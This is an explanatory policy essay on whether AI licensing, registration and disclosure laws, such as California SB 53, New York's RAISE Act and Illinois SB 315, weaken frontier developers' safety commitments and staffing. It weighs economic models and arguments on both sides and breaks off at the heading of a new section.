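# Do licensing and registration lead AI developers to weaken safety commitments and lose safety staff?

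## Licensing, registration and what they require of AI developers

Frontier developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of them publish a safety framework, which sets out how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models, such as help with building a biological weapon. Until recently these frameworks were voluntary commitments, meaning safety promises that no law required. A developer that broke its own framework could expect criticism, but no state had a law that penalised the breach itself.

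California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026. Laws in New York and Illinois follow in January 2027, and several proposals in Congress would go much further, up to requiring AI companies to hold a federal charter to operate. Supporters expect such laws to make developers keep their safety commitments. Critics worry that a company that needs something from the government, or can be fined for breaking its own promises, will promise less, speak more cautiously in public and lose its safety staff. Which outcome is more plausible depends a lot on what a given law requires and what the government can take away.

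### Forms of legal recognition

Legal recognition is any status that a state grants and an organisation wants or needs. The rules that now apply to AI developers, or that legislators have proposed, take five forms, listed here from mildest to strictest.

A **disclosure duty** requires a company to publish certain documents or send them to an authority. The company receives no licensed or registered status in return, so the authority has nothing to refuse or withdraw. The authority can go to court over a missing or false document, but the company keeps operating in the meantime.

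**Registration** requires a company to give its name and details to an authority. The authority can return an incomplete form and penalise a company that does not file, but it has no general power to refuse registration because it objects to a company's products or safety practices.

**Certification in return for protection from liability** is optional. The state, or a private body it has approved, checks a company against a standard, and a company that passes gets some protection from lawsuits over harm. California's SB 813, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed such a scheme for AI. The certifier can refuse or withdraw the certificate. A company without one can keep operating but bears the full legal risk, so the pressure to be certified depends on how large the lawsuits are likely to be.

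A **licence** is permission to do something that would otherwise be illegal. The authority can refuse it, attach conditions to it or revoke it, and it can apply to a whole company or a single model. A power to block releases is similar, except that the developer can go ahead unless the authority intervenes, rather than having to wait for approval.

A **charter** goes further because it permits the company itself to exist as a certain kind of business, such as a national bank in the United States. Its conditions can cover ownership, the make-up of the board and the lines of business the company may enter, and losing the charter ends the business.

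These forms put pressure on a developer in two ways. The first is through discretion: an official who can refuse a licence has leverage, so the applicant has a reason to please that official even on matters the rules do not mention. A registrar who must accept every complete form has very little leverage. The second is through penalties for specific breaches, which somebody has to prove. A developer can reduce its exposure to penalties by promising less, whether or not any official wants it to. The American state laws rely almost entirely on penalties, so early evidence from California is relevant to the effects of penalties but much less relevant to those of discretion.

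### The state laws

California enacted SB 53, a disclosure law, in September 2025. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer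 or user.

A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that addresses ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could become catastrophic, the safeguards that follow, third-party risk assessment, the protection of model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) and the risks from the company's internal use of its models. The developer must describe how it "approaches" each subject. The statute does not set the thresholds or prescribe the safeguards, so a framework with one loosely worded threshold could probably satisfy the same clause as a framework with five precise ones.

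The statute does require a developer to follow what it has written. A large developer that fails to comply with its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek. This creates an unusual legal minimum (the level of safety effort that the law requires of everyone it covers). The minimum that applies to all developers is low and mostly procedural, but anything extra that a company writes down becomes enforceable against that company alone.

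Developers can still rewrite their frameworks. After a material change, a large developer has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The new version can legally be weaker than the old one, and no official has to approve it.

The remaining duties affect what outsiders can observe. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and state how much third-party evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months, but those summaries are exempt from California's public records law. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic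 risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which is roughly what people usually mean by safety staff. A developer may not retaliate against such an employee for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior about a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and present the reports to officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

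New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, adds a registration requirement. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one in March 2026. The final version adopted California's computing and revenue thresholds, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), but kept a much shorter 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

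The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a section of state law, bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement resembles a licence, but the section contains no power to reject a complete statement. The required details are administrative (the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three contact persons), and none concern the safety of its models. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, or $365,000 over a full year, plus any unpaid share of the office's running costs.

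The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", meaning the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) within the state's Department of Financial Services. The office has rulemaking authority, so New York could ask for more information without passing a new statute. It would presumably need a new statute to refuse registration on safety grounds. The office is still small. *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, a September 2026 report by the local radio station WRFA, describes the appointment of the office's first full-time employee.

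New York's registration portal is now open, and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. The state may take enforcement action against companies that do not, though a spokesperson declined to explain how, according to the payments trade publication The Paypers (2026). A new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review the safety frameworks that companies submit. Substantive failures, such as a large developer breaking its own framework, carry larger penalties than a missing registration, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*). The Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November (National Law Review, 2026), so the state has at least begun to prepare to impose these penalties.

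Illinois has gone furthest. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026, and its duties start in two stages. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027, renewed every year. The whistleblower rules start on the same day, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The duties to publish and follow a framework and to hire an independent auditor every year start on 1 January 2028, although a company that first qualifies as a large developer after that date gets 90 days to hire its auditor.

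The audit has no counterpart in California or New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has designated and empowered senior people to carry out its safety duties. No other provision in the three laws requires an outsider to examine the standing of the staff responsible. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

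| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Registration of large developers | None | Due by 1 January 2027, renewed every two years | From 1 January 2027, renewed every year |
| Published framework | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Independent audit | None | None | From 1 January 2028 |
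| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty for breaking one's own framework | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Neither California's statute nor the registration rules in New York and Illinois let an official suspend a developer or stop a model on safety grounds. The fines are also modest for companies of this size. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue and a $3 million fine is 0.6%. Fines for several violations could add up, and a public lawsuit by an Attorney General would hurt the developer more than the fine, but these sums alone seem unlikely to force a large change in how a frontier developer works.

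The laws also follow industry practice to a considerable extent. California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that the major developers had already made frameworks a best practice and that the bill aimed to make reporting more consistent. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared nine public and private approaches and found that bills that mirrored industry practice became law while more demanding ones failed. California's SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, met strong industry opposition, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Legislators removed mandatory third-party evaluation from drafts of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A close match between the laws and developers' commitments therefore does not show that the laws shaped the commitments, because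 the commitments may have shaped the laws.

### The European Union and China

The EU's AI Act gives its authority more to withhold from developers. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. A provider must notify the European Commission when a model passes the threshold for "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties, including through a safety framework. According to a CSIS comparison, the EU regime covers more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law.

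Providers don't need the Commission's permission to release a model, so this is still a duty to disclose, with an added duty to notify. After release, the Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million, compared with $3 million for a repeat violation in New York. The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since August 2026, so they have had little time to affect anyone's behaviour.

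China may have the nearest thing to a licence. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers of public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Although this is formally registration, the authorities review a service before it opens to the public and can hold the filing back, so an unsuccessful applicant cannot launch lawfully. The comparison with American proposals is imperfect because the Chinese review deals largely with illegal and politically sensitive content. A provider that adapts to it may become more careful about what its chatbot says without changing how it handles the catastrophic risks that SB 53 covers.

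### Proposals in Congress

The United States has no federal licence for AI developers. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement under which companies give the government access to models before release, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, has agreements with five developers. But on 12 June 2026, according to CSIS, the government used export controls to block non-US citizens from accessing Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models. A developer could reasonably conclude that it needs the government's goodwill even without a licensing law, which makes regulated and unregulated periods harder to distinguish.

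Anthropic's proposal is among the lightest of the legislative proposals. Its Frontier Model Transparency Framework, published as a recommendation to state, federal or international legislators, would require the largest developers to disclose their safety practices but would not let any authority refuse a model. CSIS expressed surprise that the framework left out measures to protect model weights, because all the other approaches CSIS compared included them.

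The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, is still changing. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might advance it without Obernolte. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. The reported changes do not include a licensing requirement.

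A draft bill under negotiation in the Senate would let the government block the release of certain models it judges unsafe, though developers could challenge those decisions in federal court. It would also impose a duty of care on developers, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises Reuters reporting that relied on Senate aides and other people close to the talks. By mid-September, the negotiators had published no text and had not settled how much power the government would hold or who would run the safety tests. Those details will determine how much discretion officials would have, and so how much reason developers would have to please them.

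The strictest proposal comes from Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, who released the outline of a National AI Charter Act on 1 October 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes the framework, which she has not yet introduced as a bill. An AI company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, while smaller companies would apply to a new National AI Charter Authority. Every charter would need reapproval after ten years. High-risk systems would also need federal approval before release, a requirement that resembles a product licence.

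Several of its conditions concern safety staff. Each company would have an independent chief safety officer who reports to the board, and the board would include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. Executives would certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. Federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown. These conditions would give safety staff a formal position that they lack under current American law. The charter requirement would also make every large developer's existence depend on a periodic vote by politicians, giving the state about as much discretion over a company as it can have. The outline does not define "AI company", so it is unclear who would need a charter.

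Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November midterm elections, so stricter bills are more likely to advance from January. The result also makes the Senate draft's future less certain, because two of its three negotiators are Republicans who lead the Senate and its Commerce Committee under the outgoing majority.

### Four outcomes to keep apart

A developer can become "weaker on safety" in at least four senses, and each needs its own evidence.

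The most visible part of a developer's safety commitments is what it promises, mainly in its safety framework. These promises are hard to compare over time because a framework from 2024 was a voluntary commitment, while one published under SB 53 is a compliance framework. Breaching the latter can bring a penalty, and lawyers will read every sentence with that in mind. Vaguer wording in the later document may therefore reflect lower ambition or only greater legal caution.

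The tests a developer runs, the safeguards it applies and the releases it delays are harder to see. Published summaries of risk assessments show some of this, but much of the detail stays inside the company or goes to the state in confidence. Illinois' auditors will not start until 2028.

Regulation can also affect what a developer says in public, including how its executives describe the dangers of AI, what they tell legislators and which bills they support. SB 53 does this directly by banning misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A licensing authority could do it indirectly, if companies came to believe that alarming or critical remarks would count against them.

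The last outcome is a change in who works on safety. Safety staff research, test or limit the risks of models, while compliance staff show that the company has met its legal duties. A law that requires quarterly filings and an annual audit will almost certainly lead a developer to hire more compliance staff, so the combined number of "safety and compliance" staff could rise while the number of safety staff falls.

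A developer's written commitments, safety practices, public statements and staffing can change independently. A legal department might delete a promise to run a certain test before every release while the testing team goes on running it. A company might also keep an ambitious framework but test less carefully, in ways that an Attorney General could not easily prove. Executives can soften their public language to win over an official without changing anything inside the company. Researchers leave for better pay, for start-ups or over disagreements unrelated to regulation, and some go to outside evaluators (independent organisations that test models or check developers' claims), where they continue the same work.

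The outcomes can still affect one another with a delay. If a company drops a promise and its safety researchers resign in protest, its testing may get worse a year later. The order of events therefore matters, but the dates of the laws are a limited guide to it because developers prepare before a law takes effect. A revision in late 2025 may be a response to SB 53 even though the statute was not yet in force. The three state laws also cover largely the same companies, which leaves few unregulated frontier developers for comparison. Frontier developers below the $500 million revenue threshold have no duty to publish a framework and could serve as a comparison group, but they are few and differ from OpenAI or Google in much more than their legal duties.

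## The case that legal recognition weakens safety commitments

People who expect licensing or registration to weaken safety commitments usually treat several arguments as one. At least five rest on different causes, so evidence against one may not refute the others. A developer might write vaguer promises, treat the legal minimum as its target, stop criticising the officials it depends on, or move its safety researchers onto paperwork. Established companies might also shape the rules to fit what they already do.

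### Vaguer promises

A precise safety commitment earns a developer trust, but it also makes a breach easy to prove, which is a legal risk once a breach can bring a fine. If a framework promises a named test before every release, the state's lawyers need to find only one release without it. A breach is much harder to prove if the framework promises testing "where appropriate". The company's lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer the vaguer wording, which makes it harder for outsiders to notice if testing declines.

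The fines alone give companies a fairly weak reason to weaken their safety commitments. Suppose a company thinks it has a 10% chance each year of accidentally breaking a particular promise, and a 50% chance that California would discover the breach and win the maximum $1 million. The expected fine is $50,000 a year, which is trivial for a large developer. Companies must fear something larger for the legal risk to matter, such as a public lawsuit or private claims that cite the breach. Lawyers may also be cautious because they would be blamed for a breach but get no credit for an ambitious promise.

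Companies may also keep their commitments modest to avoid stricter enforcement. *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2016) models companies that can show how green they are by regulating themselves. Doing so may prevent legislation, but if legislation passes anyway, regulators with discretion over enforcement may demand more from the greener companies. A capable company therefore has a reason to hide what it could do. SB 53 creates a simple version of this problem, because a more ambitious framework gives the Attorney General more to enforce. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic has also criticised rigid commitments, but his argument belongs with the history of the frameworks themselves.

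If developers moved numbers, deadlines and named tests from their frameworks to blog posts or other documents that no law covers once the frameworks became enforceable, that would suggest this mechanism is real. Keeping those details in the frameworks would be evidence against it.

### The legal minimum as a target

The second argument, displacement, is that a legal minimum can reduce voluntary effort. Some developers do more than the law requires partly because customers, investors and recruits reward them for being safer than their rivals. If the state certifies every company that meets the minimum, these groups may stop looking for further differences, and developers would then gain less from extra effort.

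A law can also weaken safety commitments inside a company. Managers and safety staff who would otherwise have to decide for themselves how much testing is enough can defer to the legal requirement, and a manager who wants to release a model sooner can answer that the company complies. Penalties may also lead companies to treat violations as something they can pay for. In a well-known experiment, more parents arrived late after day-care centres began fining them for it.

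A small example shows when displacement lowers safety overall. Suppose a developer gains r in reputation for each unit of safety effort s, and that effort costs s²/2, so its net gain is rs − s²/2. One more unit of effort adds r and costs about s, so the developer adds effort until s = r. A leading developer with r = 6 chooses an effort of 6, and its rival with r = 2 chooses 2, for an average of 4. These numbers are illustrative.

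Now suppose the state sets a minimum effort of 4 and certifies both developers. Customers treat the certificate as good enough, so the reward for each unit of effort halves, to 3 for the leader and 1 for the rival. At those rewards the developers would choose efforts of 3 and 1, but the law requires 4, so both do exactly 4. The leader falls from 6 to 4, the rival rises from 2 to 4, and the average stays at 4. Someone who studied only one developer would conclude that the law had weakened or strengthened safety, depending on which one they chose.

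In general, each developer does the larger of the legal minimum and its own reduced r. The table gives the leader's effort, the rival's effort and their average for several combinations.

| Legal minimum | Reward unchanged | Reward down by a quarter | Reward halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 and 2 (average 4) | 4.5 and 2 (3.25) | 3 and 2 (2.5) |
| 3 | 6 and 3 (4.5) | 4.5 and 3 (3.75) | 3 and 3 (3) |
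| 4 | 6 and 4 (5) | 4.5 and 4 (4.25) | 4 and 4 (4) |
| 5 | 6 and 5 (5.5) | 5 and 5 (5) | 5 and 5 (5) |

The leader does less whenever the reward falls and the minimum is below 6, but the average can still rise. It rises if the minimum is above 2 when the reward does not change, above 3.5 when the reward falls by a quarter, and above 4 when the reward halves. The worst result in the table occurs when the minimum is low but customers still conclude from it that every developer is safe enough.

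SB 53 sets a low minimum, but it gives developers no certificate and makes them publish information that customers could use to compare them, so it may not reduce the reward for extra effort. Registration in New York or Illinois is weak evidence of safety, since the state must accept any complete form. The example fits certification schemes and licences much better.

The average may also be the wrong measure. The rival's improvement matters more than the leader's decline if one careless developer could cause a catastrophe, but the leader's decline matters more if its safety research normally spreads to the whole industry. The rival may also leave the market. At a minimum of 4, it spends 8 on safety and gains only 4 in reputation, so it needs other profits to cover the loss. Lutz (2005), in *Regulatory Standards Can Lead to Predation*, modelled a more extreme case, in which a high enough minimum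 lets a domestic company with a cost advantage drive a foreign rival out of the market.

This mechanism predicts that developers well above the legal minimum will move towards it. If these developers kept up testing and safeguards that a law didn't require for several years after it took effect, that would be strong evidence against the mechanism.

### What the economic models predict

Published models differ on whether a minimum standard makes the leader do less. *Environmental quality in a differentiated duopoly facing a minimum quality standard* (Farzin and Akao, 2013) has a result close to the example above. In its model of two companies competing on environmental quality, a low minimum has no effect. An intermediate one forces the higher-cost company to improve but always leads the lower-cost company to reduce its quality. The wider effects depend on the companies' cost difference and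 market shares, and on how easily customers can switch between the products.

Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell (1998), in *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards*, found the opposite for the leader. If the regulator sets the minimum first, both companies raise their quality. The minimum makes the two products more alike, which intensifies price competition, and the leader presumably improves its product to stay distinct. Prices and industry profits fall, but total welfare rises.

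For AI, the effect depends mainly on how a leading developer benefits from its safety work. If it profits from being visibly safer than its rivals, a minimum standard that makes them safer could push it to do more. If it mainly profits from a general level of trust, a certificate might supply that trust for less money. Banks and hospitals buying AI systems may well care about the difference between two certified developers, but most people using a chatbot probably won't.

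It also matters whether the company or the regulator acts first. In *Quality Leadership when Regulatory Standards are Forthcoming*, Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell (2000) modeled a high-quality company that can commit to a level of quality before the regulator acts. They showed that the regulator then sets a weaker standard, and welfare falls. This is the reverse of the usual worry that a law weakens commitments. They warned about long delays between a decision to regulate and the rules themselves.

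AI developers' frameworks came before the state laws. This fits the model, but it doesn't show that California would otherwise have passed a stricter law. Developers may have another chance to move first in New York, where the DIGIT office can still write rules about what companies must disclose. They have less to gain from the delay in Illinois, where the main duties don't start until 2028 but are already in the statute.

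A second model explains why companies make voluntary commitments in the first place. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, a working paper that appeared in the *Journal of Law and Economics* in 2000, analysed a game in three stages:

1. Companies choose how much to reduce their pollution voluntarily.
2. Consumers decide whether to pay the cost of organising and lobbying for stricter rules. If they do, the companies lobby against them.
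3. The companies produce and sell their goods under whatever rules result.

Companies can clean up somewhat in the first stage so that lobbying is no longer worth the trouble for consumers. If organising is very hard for consumers, companies face no threat and do nothing. As organising gets easier, companies have to do more to prevent lobbying. If it becomes too easy, preventing lobbying may cost companies more than it saves, and they may abandon voluntary effort and fight over the rules instead.

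Maxwell and his co-authors tested the link between the threat of regulation and companies' efforts with data on 17 toxic chemicals in the American states. Total releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992 although the government did not regulate those chemicals. States with more conservation group members per person, which the economists used as a measure of the threat, had lower releases per dollar of output. This evidence is only suggestive. Environmentally minded people may choose to live in cleaner states, although the economists tried to correct for this statistically. A new federal requirement to publish toxic releases was also putting pressure on companies over the same years.

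The model implies that if AI developers made voluntary commitments to head off regulation, they lose that reason to keep them once regulation arrives. They could also retreat quickly, because a developer can rewrite its framework. The model, by contrast, assumes that companies cannot undo their voluntary effort, for instance because they have built it into their equipment.

However, the state laws have not removed the threat, because Congress may still pass a much stricter law. On this model, developers should still see some value in looking responsible. They would be most likely to retreat after a comprehensive federal law that overrode state laws and that nobody expected Congress to reopen. Maxwell and colleagues also found that heading off regulation can leave both companies and consumers better off when lobbying costs are included, so losing this kind of voluntary effort could be harmful.

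Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, apply the idea of a counterproductive minimum to AI but identify a different cause. They model a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Both contribute to safety and share the revenue. If the state sets a minimum safety standard only for the specialist, the developer can cut its safety effort because the specialist will have to make up the shortfall.

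The effect can be substantial even in the simplest version of the model. If every cost and revenue parameter is 1 and the companies split the revenue equally, the unregulated product reaches a safety level of 0.5, with each company contributing 0.25. The formulas imply that under any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5, the developer contributes nothing and the specialist raises safety only to the minimum. A minimum of 0.4 therefore produces a safety level of 0.4, a fifth lower than with no regulation.

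The American state laws avoid this problem because they apply to the developers of frontier models. Laufer and colleagues also found that well-chosen minimums for both companies can raise safety and leave both better off. Their result is a reason to worry about weak rules that cover only the businesses using AI, but it offers little support for the general claim that legal minimums reduce safety.

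### Dependence and silence

When a licensing authority has discretion, companies have a reason to avoid criticising it as well as to comply. A company that speaks out might improve policy for its competitors too, but it would bear any retaliation alone. Even if officials threaten no one, executives may soften their remarks after seeing a competitor's application stall, or merely because they can imagine it happening to them. They could also hold back warnings about AI itself if officials dislike hearing them.

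A delay can cost a developer much more than the fines under the state laws. If a three-month delay would cost $500 million in revenue, a 1% chance of causing one has an expected cost of $5 million, which is more than the largest single fine under those laws. These figures are again illustrative, but they show why modest official discretion could affect a company more than a schedule of penalties.

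*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper by Anderljung and colleagues that discusses licensing as one option, acknowledges part of this risk. It describes a real potential for narrow political interests, or corrupt and authoritarian governments, to abuse the power to constrain frontier models. Koonin's *Regulating AI Development* (2026), a Hoover Institution working paper, explains how such dependence works in banking. Banks need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, which gives supervisors leverage over them. Koonin doesn't argue that this leverage makes banks quieter, so the claim that it would make AI developers quieter remains an inference.

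Koonin doubts that AI supervisors would have as much leverage as bank supervisors, because a developer that found supervision intolerable could relocate or release its models openly. That seems easier for a small research group than for a frontier developer. A company with thousands of employees, contracts for American data centres and large American customers could not move quickly, and publishing its best model would give away much of what it sells. A licensing authority would probably have less power over a frontier developer than a bank supervisor has over a bank, but still enough to affect what executives say.

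The best test would follow one company over time. If depending on the authority makes a company less critical, it should criticise the authority less while its application is pending, more after it succeeds, and less again before renewal. Open, specific criticism from a company awaiting a decision would be strong evidence against this explanation. Softer criticism across the industry would be weaker evidence for it, because companies also change their messages when they grow, prepare to sell shares or win government contracts.

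### Compliance work and safety research

Risk summaries, incident reports and audits required by law all need technical answers. Researchers who study whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon are best able to answer that question, so at least some of the work will fall to them. Legal duties also come with deadlines, which most research lacks. A researcher with a filing due on Friday can postpone an open-ended project until the following week, and may then postpone it again.

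If a team of 50 researchers spent a tenth of its time on filings, the company would lose the equivalent of five researchers. A large developer could easily afford compliance staff to take over the routine parts, but new hires would lack the expertise to interpret the results and would still need to ask the researchers what they mean.

Researchers who joined to investigate new risks may then leave if they spend too much time documenting known ones, and the company may replace them with people skilled at documentation. The company would still file everything on time, but it would be less able to discover dangers that the forms don't cover. Managers might also discourage exploratory work, because the company might have to report an alarming result, or an opposing lawyer might find a record of it.

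Koonin comes closest to this argument when he warns that documentation requirements can turn into "compliance theater". He is concerned about whether the documents would be useful, and he doesn't discuss whether researchers would leave. He also recommends that developers keep detailed records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents for a government body to inspect, so he evidently thinks the danger is manageable.

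If a developer hired separate compliance staff and its safety researchers stayed, kept publishing and spent as much time on research as before, that would count against this mechanism. Departures would support it only if the work of the people leaving had changed.

### Rules that fit the incumbents

A substantial published debate about AI concerns regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. Officials know less about frontier models than the companies do, so they ask the companies what is feasible. The companies describe what they already do, and that becomes the standard. Established developers can comply at little cost, newcomers face a new expense, and nobody has to improve on current practice. If the standard later becomes outdated, the companies that built their procedures around it have a reason to defend it.

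*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) identifies three features that make AI especially prone to capture: rapid innovation, companies' information advantage and the concentration of resources in a few firms. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, stresses that capture can happen without corruption. Regulators meet regularly with companies, and in a complex technical field they find it hard not to defer to the people who understand it best. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about which policy outcomes would amount to capture and how the industry might bring them about. Such interviews help identify what capture would look like, but they cannot show how often it happens.

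Licensing heightens the concern because the authority decides who may compete. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress for an agency that would license AI efforts above a certain scale, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon made a similar request, according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. Critics thought the leading companies were asking for rules that would protect their position. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, objected that newcomers would need permission to build a model as good as the best existing ones, and called licensing "an extremely strong path to regulatory capture". *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* also argues that restricting advanced AI to approved companies benefits only the incumbents.

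People more open to licensing accept part of this case. *Frontier AI Regulation* concedes that licensing could concentrate power in the licensed companies, and that officials who rely on private expertise may write rules biased towards the industry.

Concentration does not by itself weaken safety commitments, though. A few protected companies might feel less pressure to rush and have more money for safety. The argument must also show that developers stop improving because neither rivals nor officials push them to. Howard offers one version of this claim, arguing that concentration creates a single point of failure and a larger profit motive that encourages risky behaviour, and that open models would let many more experts find and counter threats. The safety benefit of open models is a separate dispute, and someone who rejects it could still worry about captured regulators.

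It is also unclear how much AI companies want protective rules. Ball himself notes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulatory barriers against competitors in recent decades. He worries at least as much that other groups, including doctors, lawyers and teachers, could lobby a central regulator to restrict AI products that compete with them. He prefers optional certification by competing private bodies in exchange for protection from some lawsuits. That would reduce dependence on any single authority, but certifiers might compete for customers by being lenient, a risk he tries to address with government oversight.

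An industry can benefit from accusations of regulatory capture. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes companies that warn of capture to oppose all regulation. Anyone sceptical of corporate influence therefore has to ask who benefits from having no rule, as well as who benefits from the proposed one.

The state laws stay close to industry practice, which is broadly consistent with capture. But legislators with no particular loyalty to the industry might also copy existing practice because it is feasible and can win enough votes. Illinois' audit requirement is a partial counterexample to capture. Stronger evidence against it would be a rule that was actually enforced and that forced the largest developers to do something expensive that they had opposed and were not already doing.

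The state laws also do little to keep newcomers out, because a new company can build a frontier model and grow large before the heaviest duties apply to it. Representative Jayapal's charter system would put more of the burden on new entrants, since even small companies would need approval. The authority granting that approval would first have to acquire the necessary expertise.

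## The case that legal duties protect safety commitments

Supporters of legal duties doubt that voluntary safety commitments would last without a law. Keeping a commitment takes time and money, and the developer that made it can withdraw it. When a rival is about to release a better model, the developer has to break its commitment or risk losing customers, and it may face that choice several times a year. Supporters therefore argue that a regulated developer should be compared with the same developer under the same competitive pressure but without the law, rather than with the promises it made when competition was weaker.

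### Competition between developers

A developer that tests a model for three more weeks bears all the losses from the delay. Much of the benefit goes to other people, including the public and rival developers, who would suffer from the backlash if the model caused a disaster. Most customers can't tell a carefully tested model from a hastily tested one, so they may not pay more for the extra testing.

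Car makers faced a similar problem in the 1950s. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel 2026) recounts that Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 in 1956 and built a campaign around safety, but gained no competitive edge. Henry Ford II reportedly complained about the executive behind the campaign that "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars", and the company then scaled the campaign back. But safety evidently does not always put a company at a competitive disadvantage. In Arbel's other example, Volvo let its competitors use the three-point seat belt in 1959, and he doesn't think this was a mistake.

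Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 three weeks before it became law, warning that without the law, developers could face "growing incentives to dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. In a later post about its compliance framework, Anthropic argued that the law ensures developers' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later" as models become more capable or competition intensifies.

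SB 53 mainly makes weakened safety commitments more visible. A developer may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and a justification. In February 2026, Anthropic openly dropped a commitment to pause development, and the law did not stop it. But a developer that stops doing what its framework describes must either rewrite the framework in public or risk a penalty.

Anthropic also had a commercial reason to support the bill. By its own account, SB 53 would formalise practices that it and many competitors already followed, so the law would cost it less than it would cost a rival that had done little. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and Anthropic also wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and regulators to be able to update the rules, which would have increased its own burden.

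Anthropic says its compliance framework covers its legal duties, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and may go beyond them. So SB 53's penalty for breaking a framework presumably doesn't apply to promises that appear only in the voluntary policy.

### A game with two developers

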